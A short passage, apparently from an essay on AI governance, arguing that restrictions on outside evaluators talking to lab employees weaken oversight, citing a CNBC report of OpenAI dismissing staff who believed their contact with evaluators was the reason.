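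Limits on evaluators speaking to staff matter because employees know where the problems are. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that shortly before these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an employee who hears of such a dismissal has to consider the risk to her unvested equity before she talks to an evaluator, even if the evaluator holds no equity.
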